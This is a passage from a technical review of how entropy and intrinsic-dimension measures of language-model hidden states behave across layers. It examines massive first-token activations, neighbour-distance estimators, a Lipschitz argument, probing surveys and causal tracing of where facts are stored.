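where $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the matrix-based entropy of the other 511 tokens. If those tokens all point the same way, $H_{\text{rest}}$ is 0. If they are all perpendicular to one another, it is 6.24. The entropy of the layer is therefore between 0.19 and 0.50 nats, whatever the 511 tokens do, although the maximum for 512 tokens is 6.24. (The upper value is the limit that the theorem gives.) If $H_{\text{rest}}$ fell by half from its maximum, the entropy of the layer would fall by only 0.15.

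Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report jumps by factors of 1,000 to 10,000 in the first token's length, so a first token 100 times as long as the others is not an extreme case. If it is 1,000 times as long, the layer's entropy can only be between 0.004 and 0.008 nats. To learn how the other tokens are arranged, an analyst has to recalculate the entropy without the first one.

Subtracting the average state removes an offset that all tokens share, but the average includes only 1/512 of the first token's vector. That token's direction therefore still accounts for about 95% of the variance after centring.

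The first token is also an odd choice for measuring information. In a model that generates text, it attends only to itself. If the model starts every text with the same marker, as Llama 3 does, then at each layer that marker has the same state for every text. The state therefore carries no Shannon information about the text, even though it almost completely determines the entropy of the layer.

### The ablation, and what compression might be for

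Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six models on 7,500 school mathematics problems and found that the entropy fell in the same layers in which the first token's length rose. The layer-to-layer changes in the two quantities had an average correlation of −0.9 across models. Gemma 7B reaches the same state, but its first token is long from the start, and $M/R$ rises because the other tokens get shorter. In Pythia models, the pattern is present after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, so it does not depend on most of what the model learns.

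To test whether the massive activation causes the compression, the researchers removed the update that the MLP in the first layer of LLaMA3 8B writes to the first token. The massive activation did not form, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02 bits. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the massive activation builds up in more than one stage, and the researchers had to remove every stage to eliminate the compression.

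The paper gives these entropies in bits but also calls them normalised, so 0.5 could mean 0.5 bits or half the maximum entropy. Matrix-based entropy is at least $-\log_2 p_1$, where $p_1$ is the anisotropy, so at 0.5 bits one direction would still have at least 71% of the total squared length after the ablation. Something other than the massive activation would then be keeping the layer highly anisotropic. If 0.5 is instead half the maximum, the remaining spread is considerable. On either reading, the massive activation caused the fall from about 0.5 to 0.02.

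Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues believe that this compression has a function. On their account, roughly the first fifth of the layers mix information between tokens. In the middle layers, many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. That token adds almost nothing to the states that attend to it, so the mixing largely stops. The last 15% of the layers bring the token states back to similar lengths and refine the prediction. The researchers write that a few dominant directions in the middle layers preserve high-level context while the model discards redundant detail, and they cite good classification results from those layers.

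The claim about mixing is plausible, and it concerns what attention adds to a state. A head that adds almost nothing leaves the state almost unchanged. The claim about discarded detail needs separate evidence, because the theorem and the ablation concern only the spread of the states. The dominant direction is also unlikely to hold the layer's high-level context, because nearly all the squared length along it comes from the first token, which cannot receive anything from later tokens.

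Models without a fixed starting marker behave much the same. Qwen3-4B has none, so its first token differs from text to text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the massive activation in this model to the seventh layer, where normalisation and the MLP together amplify the first token. After that layer, the first token's state points in nearly the same direction for every input. That position does seem to lose usable information about its token, although states with a cosine close to 1 can still differ slightly.

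Shi and colleagues also tested whether this uniformity improves the model's performance. They masked some of the coordinates that the normalisation before attention amplifies most, which let the first token's state vary more. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, scores on five benchmarks rose slightly, by between 0.1 and 0.9 percentage points. The masking weakened the attention sinks but did not remove them. Like the earlier experiment that replaced massive activations with their averages, this result fits the view that the activations are useful to the model, but it suggests that they are normally somewhat stronger than necessary.

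### Ratios of neighbour distances

Distances between near neighbours better reflect the geometry of the other 511 tokens, because one remote point is not a near neighbour of any of them. The three common estimators of intrinsic dimension all use these distances.

Nearest-neighbour estimators of intrinsic dimension use the fact that, if points are evenly dense around $x$, the number within distance $r$ grows as $r^d$. To include twice as many points, the radius has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a sheet, 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.02 in 40. So the closer the ratio of distances to successive neighbours is to 1, the higher the estimated dimension.

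Let $r_i$ be the distance from a point $x$ to its $i$-th nearest neighbour. The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) uses the first $k$ neighbours:

$$\hat d_{\text{MLE}}=\frac{k-1}{\sum_{i<k}\log(r_k/r_i)}$$

Analysts then combine the results for all the points into one number. TwoNN uses only the two nearest neighbours of each of the $n$ points. If they lie at distances $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the $j$-th point, the estimate is

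$$\hat d_{\text{TwoNN}}=\frac{n}{\sum_j\log(b_j/a_j)}.$$

If the second neighbour is about 10% farther away than the first on average, the logarithm of the ratio of their distances averages about 0.1, and the dimension estimate, which is the reciprocal of that average, is about 10. A single massive token among 512 is nearly equally far from all the others, so its logarithm is close to zero and raises the estimate by only about 0.2%.

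Gride, short for "generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator", uses more distant pairs, usually the $m$-th and $2m$-th neighbours. If $\mu$ is the ratio of the two distances, its probability density in $d$ dimensions is

$$f(\mu\mid d)=\frac{d\,(\mu^d-1)^{m-1}}{B(m,m)\,\mu^{(2m-1)d+1}},\qquad \mu>1,$$

where $B(m,m)$ is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The estimate is the value of $d$ that makes the observed ratios most likely. With $m=1$, this is TwoNN. Larger values of $m$ measure the cloud at a coarser scale.

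All three estimators assume that the density is roughly constant within a neighbourhood, which becomes unrealistic in high dimensions. If 5,000 points are scattered evenly in a ball, the point nearest the centre is typically about 40% of the way to the surface in ten dimensions. In 100 dimensions, it is over 90% of the way, so even the smallest neighbourhood that contains a point is nearly as wide as the ball. A larger sample helps little, because halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes about 1,000 times as many points in ten dimensions and about a trillion times as many in 40.

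Schulte and Rügamer measured the resulting error by drawing samples of 5,000 points from balls of known dimension. Both the MLE and TwoNN underestimated the dimension, and the gap widened sharply as the true dimension rose. The dimension of the space containing the ball made little difference. Because of this bias, researchers often call their estimates lower bounds. Lower bounds would be enough for comparing layers if a higher true dimension always gave a higher estimate.

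### How far the neighbourhood reaches

An ID estimate can also depend on how many different words the sample contains. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, cut off Wikipedia passages at a chosen word and collected the last-token states from Qwen3-8B. In ordinary text, passages ending in nouns had a much higher ID estimate than passages ending in prepositions, but the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample about 43. When they used 25 words of each kind with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher estimate. The first result therefore doesn't show that nouns have richer representations.

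They explain the reversal by counting neighbours. States for the same final word usually form a cluster. Suppose a sample of $N$ passages contains $n$ different final words, so that each cluster has $N/n$ members, and suppose that Gride compares neighbours $k/2$ and $k$. While $k$ is smaller than the cluster, both neighbours can belong to the same word, and the estimate describes how that word's state varies with context. Once $k/2$ reaches the size of the cluster, both neighbours must belong to other words, and the estimate describes how different words are arranged. The switch begins at

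$$n=\frac Nk.$$

A sample of 10,000 passages has an average of $k=128$ passages per word when it covers about 78 words. The original preposition sample had an average of about 230 passages per word, so many of its neighbourhoods could lie within a single word's cluster. The noun sample had about four per word, so its neighbourhoods had to contain many nouns. The first comparison was therefore largely between variation in a preposition's contexts and variation among nouns.

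Osman and colleagues tested the formula with six values of $k$ from 16 to 512 and eleven samples of 10,000 passages each, in which the number of different final nouns ranged from one to 10,000. The switch occurred where the formula predicts. Adding nouns lowered the estimate below the switch and raised it above the switch until it levelled off. They found the same switch in seven other models, with the MLE instead of Gride, and with a mixture of word classes.

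Each of the eleven samples has 10,000 passages. If the passages in a sample are all different, identifying which one the model read takes 13.3 bits, so the states of an injective model carry 13.3 bits for every sample. But the ID estimate at the same layer of the same model changed with the number of nouns.

The shape of a geometry profile is more robust than its height. The peak in the middle layers appeared both within the clusters of single words and across different words. But in the sample at the switch between these two cases, a second, sharper peak appeared in the late layers, which Osman and colleagues attribute to the method. Nearly all of a state's closest neighbours ended in the same word in early and middle layers, but only 20–40% did in the final layers of the most varied samples. A neighbourhood of fixed size can therefore lie within one cluster early in the model and extend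 beyond it later. Someone who had measured only the sample at the switch might have mistaken the second peak for a new stage of processing.

### Sample size, noise and corpus

*Less is More* (2025) examines several of these choices on RoBERTa. It applies TwoNN to each token's neighbourhood, usually 128 points out of a sample of 60,000, and averages the results. On a collection of dialogues, half of the tokens had local estimates between about 5.5 and 8, so a layer may have no single dimension to report. The average became stable as the sample grew, while smaller neighbourhoods gave more scattered estimates for individual tokens.

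Noise can raise an ID estimate, just as it raised the effective dimension of the two-direction code. In one test from *Less is More*, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 to each of 768 coordinates raised the ID estimates by more than 1.

Whether a layer seems to have compressed can depend on the corpus used to measure it. After RoBERTa was trained further on dialogues, the local dimension of one layer fell by 1.19 standard deviations on new dialogues, but in the same layer it changed by only about 0.1 on Wikipedia and on Reddit comments.

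*Less is More* also reports a case in which dimension fell as a network learned. A two-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 197 first memorised its training examples and only much later got unseen sums right. The local dimension on the training examples began to fall at about the time accuracy on unseen sums began to rise. The network may have been discarding details it had used for memorising, but it was getting better at adding.

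### Last tokens of many texts, or all tokens of one

Cheng and colleagues used the last token from each of many texts. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) estimated the ID in four models separately for each of 2,244 texts, using Gride on its first 1,024 tokens. The average estimate peaked in the early to middle layers, as it does for last tokens.

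When Viswanathan and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each text, the peak in estimated intrinsic dimension rose, and it rose more when the shuffled blocks were smaller. They report that Cheng and colleagues found that shuffling lowered the estimate for last tokens. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that the tokens of a coherent text share a subject, which keeps their states close to a few common directions, and that shuffling disrupts this. Last tokens come from unrelated texts, so their spread depends on how the texts differ from one another. A scrambled text probably gives the model less meaning to encode in the last state, so the last states can differ in fewer ways.

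Shuffling the tokens cannot reduce the Shannon information in the input. Applying one fixed reordering to every text is reversible, so it leaves the entropy unchanged, and choosing the order at random cannot lower it. The last-token estimate still fell after shuffling, even though the states of an injective model carry at least as many bits about a shuffled text as about the original.

When texts are compared at the same layer, within-text ID estimates do track one kind of information. Viswanathan and colleagues found that texts with higher ID estimates also had higher average surprisal, meaning that their tokens were harder for the model to predict. The correlation was positive in all four models, beginning in the early layers. Surprisal is the number of bits the model would need to encode each token, so a text with a low ID estimate tends to contain less information to begin with. But a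 text has the same surprisal whichever layer the analyst measures, so the correlation gives no reason to interpret a fall in the ID estimate from one layer to the next as lost information.

The choice of tokens also changes matrix-based entropy and mean cosine similarity. Schulte and Rügamer calculated the entropy of last-token states from 10,000 texts. In Pythia-6.9B and two other models, it rose in the early layers and fell later. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used the same formula on the tokens of single texts, and in Pythia-6.9B the entropy collapsed after the early layers. The main difference is that the tokens of a single text include a massive first token, while a cloud of last tokens doesn't. Schulte and Rügamer also centred their states, but centring would not have removed a massive first token. Mean cosine similarity between the last tokens of different texts stayed at roughly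 0.2 through most layers of Llama and Mistral and at roughly 0.8 in Pythia. Schulte and Rügamer note that an earlier study found the similarity between tokens of the same text rising through the layers of Llama.

The within-text estimates also partly show how the other tokens are arranged when the first has a massive activation. In Llama 3 8B, the matrix-based entropy of a text is close to zero for most of the model's depth, yet the ID estimate for the tokens of a text peaks in the early to middle layers. The two studies used different texts, and a high ID doesn't guarantee a high effective dimension. But the other tokens evidently haven't collapsed onto a line, although the entropy alone might suggest that they had.

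### A theorem against rising dimension

Schulte and Rügamer raise a more fundamental objection to ID profiles, arguing that true intrinsic dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next, so the rise that nearly every study reports must be something else.

Their argument concerns Lipschitz maps. A map $f$ is Lipschitz if there is some constant $L$ for which

$$\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert\le L\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

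for all $x$ and $y$, so that it never stretches a distance by more than a factor of $L$. Such a map sends every point within $r$ of $x$ to a point within $Lr$ of $f(x)$. The ball of radius $Lr$ around $f(x)$ therefore has at least as much probability as the original ball. The pointwise dimension compares the logarithm of this probability with the logarithm of the radius. As $r$ goes to zero, the constant $\log L$ becomes negligible next to $\log r$, and the dimension at $f(x)$ is at most the dimension at $x$. A Lipschitz map can stretch a wire, bend it or flatten it to a point, but it cannot turn it into a sheet.

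Linear layers, common activation functions and normalisation are all Lipschitz. Composing Lipschitz maps gives another Lipschitz map, which cannot raise the dimension of its input, so the true ID cannot rise with depth in a network built from these parts. Yet the estimates rise in the early layers of both image networks and language models. The rise remained when Schulte and Rügamer measured each class of images separately, so mixing classes did not cause it. They conclude that the estimates do not follow the true ID even in relative terms.

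This conclusion is correct for the dimension in the limit of zero distance. But the estimators measure dimension at the spacing of the sample, where a Lipschitz layer can raise it. For example, a layer that turned a straight wire into the one threaded through the 1,000 cells of a cube would be Lipschitz, with a large $L$. If the estimate rose from 1 to 3, it would be correct about how the points are arranged at that spacing, although the dimension in the limit would still be 1.

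### Does the theorem apply to last tokens?

The theorem requires the states at one layer to be a function of the measured states at the layer before. This holds when the analyst measures the whole layer, as Schulte and Rügamer did for convolutional image networks, but not for last-token states, because attention also brings in content from other positions.

The dimension of the last state can then rise, as a small example shows. Let two independent numbers between 0 and 1, $u$ and $v$, stand for the first and last words of a text. The last state starts as $(v,0)$, so over all texts these states fill a line segment, which has dimension 1. A layer then copies $u$ into the second coordinate. The last state becomes $(v,u)$, and over all texts these states fill a square, which has dimension 2. The layer is linear and therefore Lipschitz, and the states at both positions taken together have dimension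 2 before and after the layer.

For last tokens, the theorem therefore gives only a weaker limit. Their dimension cannot exceed that of the embeddings at all positions combined, but within that limit it can rise and fall. The same applies to the special summary token that Schulte and Rügamer measured in image transformers. That token starts as the same vector for every image, so its dimension starts at zero and can only rise from there.

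Schulte and Rügamer go further than their theorem supports when they treat the rise in estimated dimension in language models as another violation of it. Their broader claim about language models still holds for a different reason. The exact dimension is zero at every layer, so an estimate of 10 or 40 cannot be exact.

They also suggest that future estimators should, at a minimum, give estimates that do not increase through a Lipschitz network. This would be a bad test for last-token states, because it would reject an estimator that correctly gave 1 and then 2 in the example with $u$ and $v$. A fair test would use texts of equal length and join the states at all positions into one long vector before estimating the dimension.

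Attention raises a second, less serious doubt about the theorem. Schulte and Rügamer acknowledge that standard attention is not Lipschitz on unbounded inputs, because its output can change faster and faster as the input vectors get longer. It is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs, however, and most current language models keep the inputs bounded by normalising each state just before attention. With RMSNorm and a width of 4,096, for example, each state has a length of at most 64 before the learned scale factors are applied. The gated MLPs in models such as Llama multiply two functions of their input, so they are also Lipschitz only on bounded inputs, but they too receive normalised states.

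Models that route between expert networks are an exception, because a tiny change in the state can switch the expert and make the output jump. These jumps still should not raise the exact dimension. The routing divides the states into finitely many pieces, and the map on each piece is Lipschitz, so it cannot raise that piece's dimension. The union of the resulting pieces has the same dimension as the highest-dimensional one.

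The Lipschitz condition therefore holds well enough, but it guarantees little about an estimate from a finite sample. The constant $L$ can be very large, and the theorem does not limit how much a map with a large $L$ can rearrange points at the scale of the distances between sampled points.

### What the estimates follow

The estimates form very similar curves in different models, even if they don't give the exact dimension. To investigate why, Schulte and Rügamer looked at the neighbour distances themselves, using last-token states from Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

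The distances between states and their neighbours grew with depth. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which brought their ratios closer to 1. For example, if a state's first and second neighbours are at distances of 1 and 1.1, their ratio is typical of about 10 dimensions. If both distances grow by 1, they become 2 and 2.1, a ratio typical of about 20 dimensions. In later layers, the distances to far neighbours grew slightly faster, and the dimension estimates fell a little.

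Neither the width of the layers nor the mean cosine can explain this, because the width is 4,096 throughout and the mean cosine hardly changed. The average length of the states grew in step with the neighbour distances, and Schulte and Rügamer consider this expansion a likely cause. But uniform scaling leaves the estimate unchanged, so the states must also have moved apart unevenly or into new directions.

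They found the closest match with matrix-based entropy, which rose and fell with the ID estimate in all three language models and in several image networks. They propose that an ID profile describes how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions. If that is right, ID and entropy profiles of the same last-token states are not independent evidence, and neither measures how much the states reveal about the text.

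The curves match in shape, but this does not establish a general law. The results for Llama 3 8B suggest that one massive token can completely separate the two measures within a single text.

### What a reported profile should state

A reader can interpret a geometry profile only if the report on it includes at least the following:

- The tokens: whether the points are last tokens of many texts or all tokens of one, which final words they include, and whether the first token is among them. For tokens of one text, it is worth giving entropy and anisotropy both with and without the first token.
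- The corpus, including the length of the texts and any shuffling. A profile from one corpus may not hold for another.
- The sample size, with the variation between repeated samples. Viswanathan and colleagues consider their within-text estimates reliable only from about 500 tokens upwards.
- The scale, meaning which neighbours the estimator compares. If many texts end in the same word, the number of texts per word belongs here too.
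- The estimator, by name and with its settings, since "intrinsic dimension" may refer to the MLE, TwoNN, Gride or a count of principal components.
- The preprocessing: where in the layer the states come from, and whether the analyst centred, normalised, standardised or de-duplicated them.

One sentence is often enough to describe the tokens, sample and estimator, for example, "We estimated intrinsic dimension using Gride with the 32nd and 64th neighbours, on uncentred residual-stream states after each layer, for the last tokens of 10,000 Wikipedia passages that each ended in a different word, and averaged the estimates over four samples."

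## Layer profiles as evidence of where knowledge is held

If a geometry profile comes with all these details and looks the same on fresh samples, its defenders can make the modest claim that the bends in the curve mark the layers where a model turns words into representations useful for other tasks. The injectivity theorem doesn't refute this claim, because the claim is about usable information. Several surveys of whole models support it, some with good evidence.

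### Four surveys

The strongest result comes from Cheng and colleagues, who trained small neural networks on the last-token states of each layer to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, whether it made sense, and whether it described two events in a plausible order. Accuracy generally reached or approached its maximum within the ID peak. The accuracy of linear classifiers for film-review sentiment and toxic comments also levelled off there. In OPT-6.7B, the ID peak came later than in the other four models, from about layer 17 to layer 23, and the probes also reached their best scores later. This shared delay would be surprising if the ID peak and probe accuracy both merely depended on how many layers the text had passed through.

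Models learn this peak during training, since Cheng and colleagues found none in untrained models and saw it grow as Pythia was trained. The peak also began at an earlier layer in models that predicted text better, with a Spearman correlation of 0.65 between its onset and average surprisal. The reported p-value of 0.01 overstates the evidence for this correlation because it treats 15 combinations of model and corpus as independent, although there were only five models.

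In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) averaged each protein's states over all positions and estimated ID with TwoNN. In three protein models, the estimate rose to between 20 and 32 in the first third of the layers, then stayed between 5 and 7 for more than half of the model's depth. They also measured the fraction of a protein's ten nearest neighbours that were distant evolutionary relatives with a similar structure. This fraction was about 0.8 on the low-ID plateau and 0.4 in the last layer. One could therefore have picked a good layer from the ID profile without any labels, and using the plateau improved an existing method of searching for related proteins by about 6%.

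Valeriani and colleagues found something similar in image models, where neighbours shared a label most often at about 40% of the depth. In the two larger models, ID dips there between two peaks. The smallest model has only one peak, so no such dip, but its neighbours also shared a label most often at about 40%. For these three models, choosing the layer at 40% of the depth would have worked at least as well as looking for a dip.

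To find where a model's answer becomes fixed, Joshi and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to a range of models and applied each model's own final readout to the residual stream after every layer. On science questions, the steepest rise in accuracy always followed the peak in the intrinsic dimension (ID) of the MLP output. On questions about cause and effect, accuracy rose as ID fell from its peak. But in the larger Pythia models doing arithmetic, accuracy began to rise at a low point in the residual stream's ID.

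The final readout is also a poor way to identify the layer where a decision forms. Salfati's experiment on Mistral 7B showed that it can miss information that a readout trained for the middle layers detects. The accuracy jump that Joshi and colleagues saw may therefore mark the layer where the answer takes a form the final readout can decode, even if a probe could have read it several layers earlier.

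In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used hidden states as text embeddings for 32 classification, clustering and ranking tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by an average of 2% to 16% depending on the model. The best layer was often about halfway through the model. In Pythia, matrix-based entropy dips at these layers, and Skean and colleagues conclude that the model discards noise there and keeps what matters.

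Skean and colleagues' own comparisons make this explanation doubtful. BERT keeps a high entropy throughout, and Mamba, which processes text without attention, has a fairly flat profile, yet intermediate layers beat the last layer in both. The entropy valley is therefore not necessary for the advantage. In Pythia 410M, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trace the valley to the massive activation of the first token. A simpler explanation for the advantage is that the last layers specialise in predicting the missing or next token, which makes them worse for other purposes. Skean and colleagues also mention this specialisation.

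They also report strong correlations between task scores and all their metrics, including entropy, across the layers of Pythia-410M. They used distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and so doesn't show whether high or low entropy goes with good scores. The model has only 24 layers, and any two quantities that change smoothly with depth will look related, so it would have helped to also report the distance correlation between task scores and layer number. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) reports a negative correlation (−0.43) between the entropy of Llama 3 8B's intermediate layers and performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The paper calls this strongly negative, but a linear correlation of that size accounts for under a fifth of the variation.

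*Layer by Layer* also makes a theoretical argument. Skean and colleagues state that $I(X;Z)\le H(Z)$, where $Z$ is the representation, and interpret $H(Z)$ as matrix-based entropy. The inequality holds for the Shannon entropy of discrete states, but it can fail for matrix-based entropy. For example, the two-direction code carries 2 bits but has a matrix-based entropy close to zero.

### High dimension or low?

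The surveys agree that something useful happens in the middle of a model, but they disagree about the shape of the cloud there.

| Survey | Points measured | Measure | How the researchers read the states | Where the states did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valeriani and colleagues | Average over positions | ID (TwoNN) | Labels of nearest neighbours | Low ID, after the first peak |
| Cheng and colleagues | Last tokens | ID (Gride) | Small neural networks and linear classifiers | From the ID peak onwards |
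| Joshi and colleagues | Last tokens | ID (three estimators) | The model's own final readout | After an ID peak, or from an ID low |
| Skean and colleagues | Tokens of one text | Matrix-based entropy | Embedding tasks | Middle layers, with low entropy in Pythia |

The difference between proteins and language explains little of this. In a preliminary test on Llama 2 70B, Valeriani and colleagues again found that neighbours most often shared the same sentiment at a minimum of the ID profile. Cheng and colleagues suggest that averaging over positions and using nearest neighbours may be partly responsible.

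Suppose one coordinate of a state is the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and $n$ other coordinates vary at random with a standard deviation of 1. A linear probe recovers the label perfectly for any $n$. The average squared distance between two states is $2n$ if they share a label and $2n+4$ if they don't. With $n=5$ and 10,000 states, nearly every state's nearest neighbour has the same label. With $n=100$, the gap of 4 is small compared with the random variation in the distances, and only about 70% of nearest neighbours match. Both sets of states contain the same information about the label, but a nearest-neighbour classifier recovers it much more accurately from the low-dimensional set. Harley and colleagues found the same difference between linear and nearest-neighbour classifiers in their image network.

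Most of the disagreement about ID may therefore be only apparent. Perhaps probes can first detect a property at the ID peak, and later layers shrink the unrelated variation until neighbouring states share the property too. Applying both probes and nearest-neighbour comparisons to the same states would test this. The entropy valley needs a separate explanation because it depends so much on one token.

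The probe scores of Cheng and colleagues are also evidence against inferring lost information from low ID. After the peak, ID fell, but accuracy on grammar, meaning, sentiment and toxicity generally stayed near its maximum, so there was no corresponding loss of usable information about these properties. Accuracy at detecting whether a particular word occurred in the sentence dropped sharply as ID rose and tended to recover after the peak, so usable information about word content was lowest around the layers with the highest ID.

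### What the dimension of a text collection predicts

One result connects ID directly to Shannon's theory through the coding length of a text, which is the total surprisal of its tokens under the model. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits, so a collection with a perplexity of 16 averages 4 bits per token and one with a perplexity of 32 averages 5.

Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni (2023), in *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models*, compared perplexity with ID across text collections that included tweets, news, code and encyclopedia articles. They used the last-token states of three OPT models and took the highest ID estimate of any layer. Collections with higher perplexity tended to have higher ID, with Spearman correlations of 0.66, 0.49 and 0.51 from the smallest model to the largest. ID also predicted how hard it was to adapt the model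 to a collection by further training. For OPT-6.7B, the correlation between ID and perplexity after this training was 0.73.

So intrinsic dimension (ID) can track information in a strict sense, as the coding length of different texts. But this correlation is across texts rather than layers, as is the correlation with surprisal that Viswanathan and colleagues found for single texts. ID also rose with the size of a collection's vocabulary (a correlation of 0.50). Vocabulary size was not positively correlated with perplexity, so ID does not track coding length alone.

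Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni tried twelve estimators of intrinsic dimension. Three gave no sensible results, and the others could produce different profiles for the same states. Estimators based on neighbour distances predicted perplexity best, and PCA was among the worst.

The 2023 study also found that scrambling the words of Wikipedia text raised ID slightly, while a later study by Cheng and colleagues found that scrambling lowered it in the middle layers. Both studies included OPT-6.7B, last tokens and Wikipedia text, so the model and the kind of token can't explain the difference. The way the passages ended might explain it. The later study cut its 20-token passages at arbitrary points, so they ended in many different words even before scrambling. If the earlier passages mostly ended in punctuation, scrambling them would have put many different words in the final position, and Osman and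 colleagues showed how much that can change an estimate. The two studies also used different estimators, and the 2023 study kept only the highest value in each profile.

### A stress test

If low or high dimension were a general sign of good representations, it might help in judging texts or the models that wrote them. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (Yusupov, Antipina and colleagues, 2026) tested eight geometric measures for this purpose. Eight models wrote or rewrote texts, and six models with up to 8 billion parameters read them. Three of the readers were also writers. The researchers computed each measure from the readers' states and averaged it over all layers.

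The geometric measures helped to identify which of six models wrote a text. A classifier using ordinary statistics such as length, perplexity and vocabulary was right 69% of the time, and adding the geometric measures raised this to 78%. The measures could also help to tell human from machine writing. When Qwen2.5-7B processed the texts, the geometric measures alone scored 0.95 on a scale where a perfect detector gets 1, compared with 0.89 for text statistics.

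However, the result depended heavily on which model read the text. The score was 0.70 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.68 with Gemma 7B. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored 0.81, so size is evidently not the main factor, although Yusupov and colleagues say that the model must be a capable one. On human texts, the choice of model accounted for 88–97% of the variance in the measures. We can therefore learn little about a text from the fact that its intrinsic dimension is 12 in one model and 9 in another.

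The measures mostly failed as indicators of quality. Two of them largely tracked text length, and after the researchers corrected for length, none agreed consistently with the five standard text metrics they tried. The clearest association was between intrinsic dimension (ID) and varied vocabulary, with a correlation of about 0.54 on one task. One ID measure dropped when the model writing the text ran at 2-bit precision, which damaged the model, but it didn't distinguish 4-bit from full precision.

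Yusupov and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over layers may have hidden differences between the writers. The writers' texts differed most in intrinsic dimension around the middle of the reading model, so a measure taken there might have told them apart better, but it still wouldn't show where the reading model's knowledge is held.

### One fact, four claims

"Where a model holds its knowledge" can refer to its weights or to its hidden states, and the surveys measured only hidden states. Take a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". Someone who says that layer 20 holds this fact may mean any of four things:

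- The weights of layer 20 store the link between the tower and Paris.
- The hidden state after layer 20 contains the answer.
- A simple reader, such as a linear probe, can extract the answer from that state.
- Later layers take the answer from that state and use it.

The residual stream shows how these can come apart. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) writes the update at each layer as $h_t^{(\ell)}=h_t^{(\ell-1)}+a_t^{(\ell)}+m_t^{(\ell)}$, where $a$ is the attention output and $m$ the MLP output. Applying this 20 times gives

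$$h_t^{(20)}=h_t^{(0)}+\sum_{\ell=1}^{20}\left(a_t^{(\ell)}+m_t^{(\ell)}\right).$$

The state after layer 20 is the starting vector plus forty updates, and only two of them come from layer 20.

In a simplified example, a single MLP in layer 4 stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Attention in the first layers combines "Eiffel" and "Tower" at the position of "Tower". The MLP responds to this combination by adding a vector that stands for Paris. No later layer cancels the vector, so it remains in the sum from layer 5 through layer 20. In layer 15, attention copies it to the position of the final word, "of", and the last layers turn it into a prediction.

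A probe at layer 20 will find Paris at both the "Tower" and "of" tokens. If we edit the MLP in layer 4 so that it adds a vector for Rome, the same probe will find Rome, even though no weight in layer 20 has changed. So finding a fact with a probe at layer 20 doesn't show that the fact is stored there.

Information here can also remain readable at a position after the model has stopped using it there. Paris is perfectly readable at "Tower" after layer 20, but attention copied it five layers earlier. If we replace the Paris vector at "Tower" with one for Rome after layer 20, the model still answers "Paris", whereas the same replacement at "of" changes the answer.

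The presence of a fact about the world in a layer, in Shannon's sense, is almost no evidence that the model has learned it. In an injective model, trained or not, the last state determines the prompt, and anyone who knows the prompt and some geography can supply an answer such as "Paris". The knowledge of geography then comes from that person rather than the model. A probe can likewise learn the answers from its own training data, so its success is evidence about the model only if it also predicts the right city for landmarks that were not in that data.

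A geometry profile shows almost none of this. If the edit from Paris to Rome were perfect and affected only texts about the tower, a profile based on 10,000 passages that don't mention the tower would be exactly the same before and after the edit, at every layer.

### Attempts to locate facts

Researchers who want to know where a fact is stored usually intervene on the model. The best-known method is causal tracing, from work by Meng and colleagues in 2022. It takes three runs. In the first, the model answers normally while the researchers save its states. In the second, they add noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower", so that the model loses the answer. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one saved state. The indirect effect of that state is

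$$\text{IE}=P(\text{Paris}\mid\text{noise, state restored})-P(\text{Paris}\mid\text{noise}).$$

If restoring the state at "Tower" after layer 11 raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.05 to 0.39, its indirect effect is 0.34.

According to *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), Meng and colleagues found that recall depended disproportionately on a few MLPs in the middle layers. They proposed that the first matrix of such an MLP computes a key from the subject, and the second retrieves a value containing the fact. Their editing method, ROME, changes the second matrix just enough to return a new value for that key. Some later writers treat this as settled. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) says this work was the first to prove that models store facts in locally editable modules. *Consistency-Aware Editing* traced 100 entities and also concludes that MLPs are the main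 store.

In causal tracing, a restored state contains the updates of all the layers below it. A large effect at layer 11 therefore shows that the answer, or what the model needs to find it, has reached that state, but any of the first eleven layers may have supplied it. Restoring the output of a single MLP narrows down the source, but it still tests only what that MLP contributes on one prompt.

The layer with the largest effect also differs between models and can change with training. *Moir* (2026) traced 100 prompts in each of six models and found the largest effect at layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B and at layer 11 in OLMo2-7B, where values were high from layer 8 to layer 14. In Qwen3, the peak shifted from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. It is more likely that this training changed how the model retrieves facts, or that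 two layers with similar effects switched rank, than that the facts moved up six layers. *Moir* also cautions that the MLP weights in these layers don't store facts in isolation.

These peaks don't match the geometric measures well either. The ID peak that Cheng and colleagues measured in Llama 3 8B began around layer 6 or 7, after the tracing peak at layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison is loose because it involves two versions of Llama and different tokens, but it doesn't support the idea that the facts are held at the ID peak.

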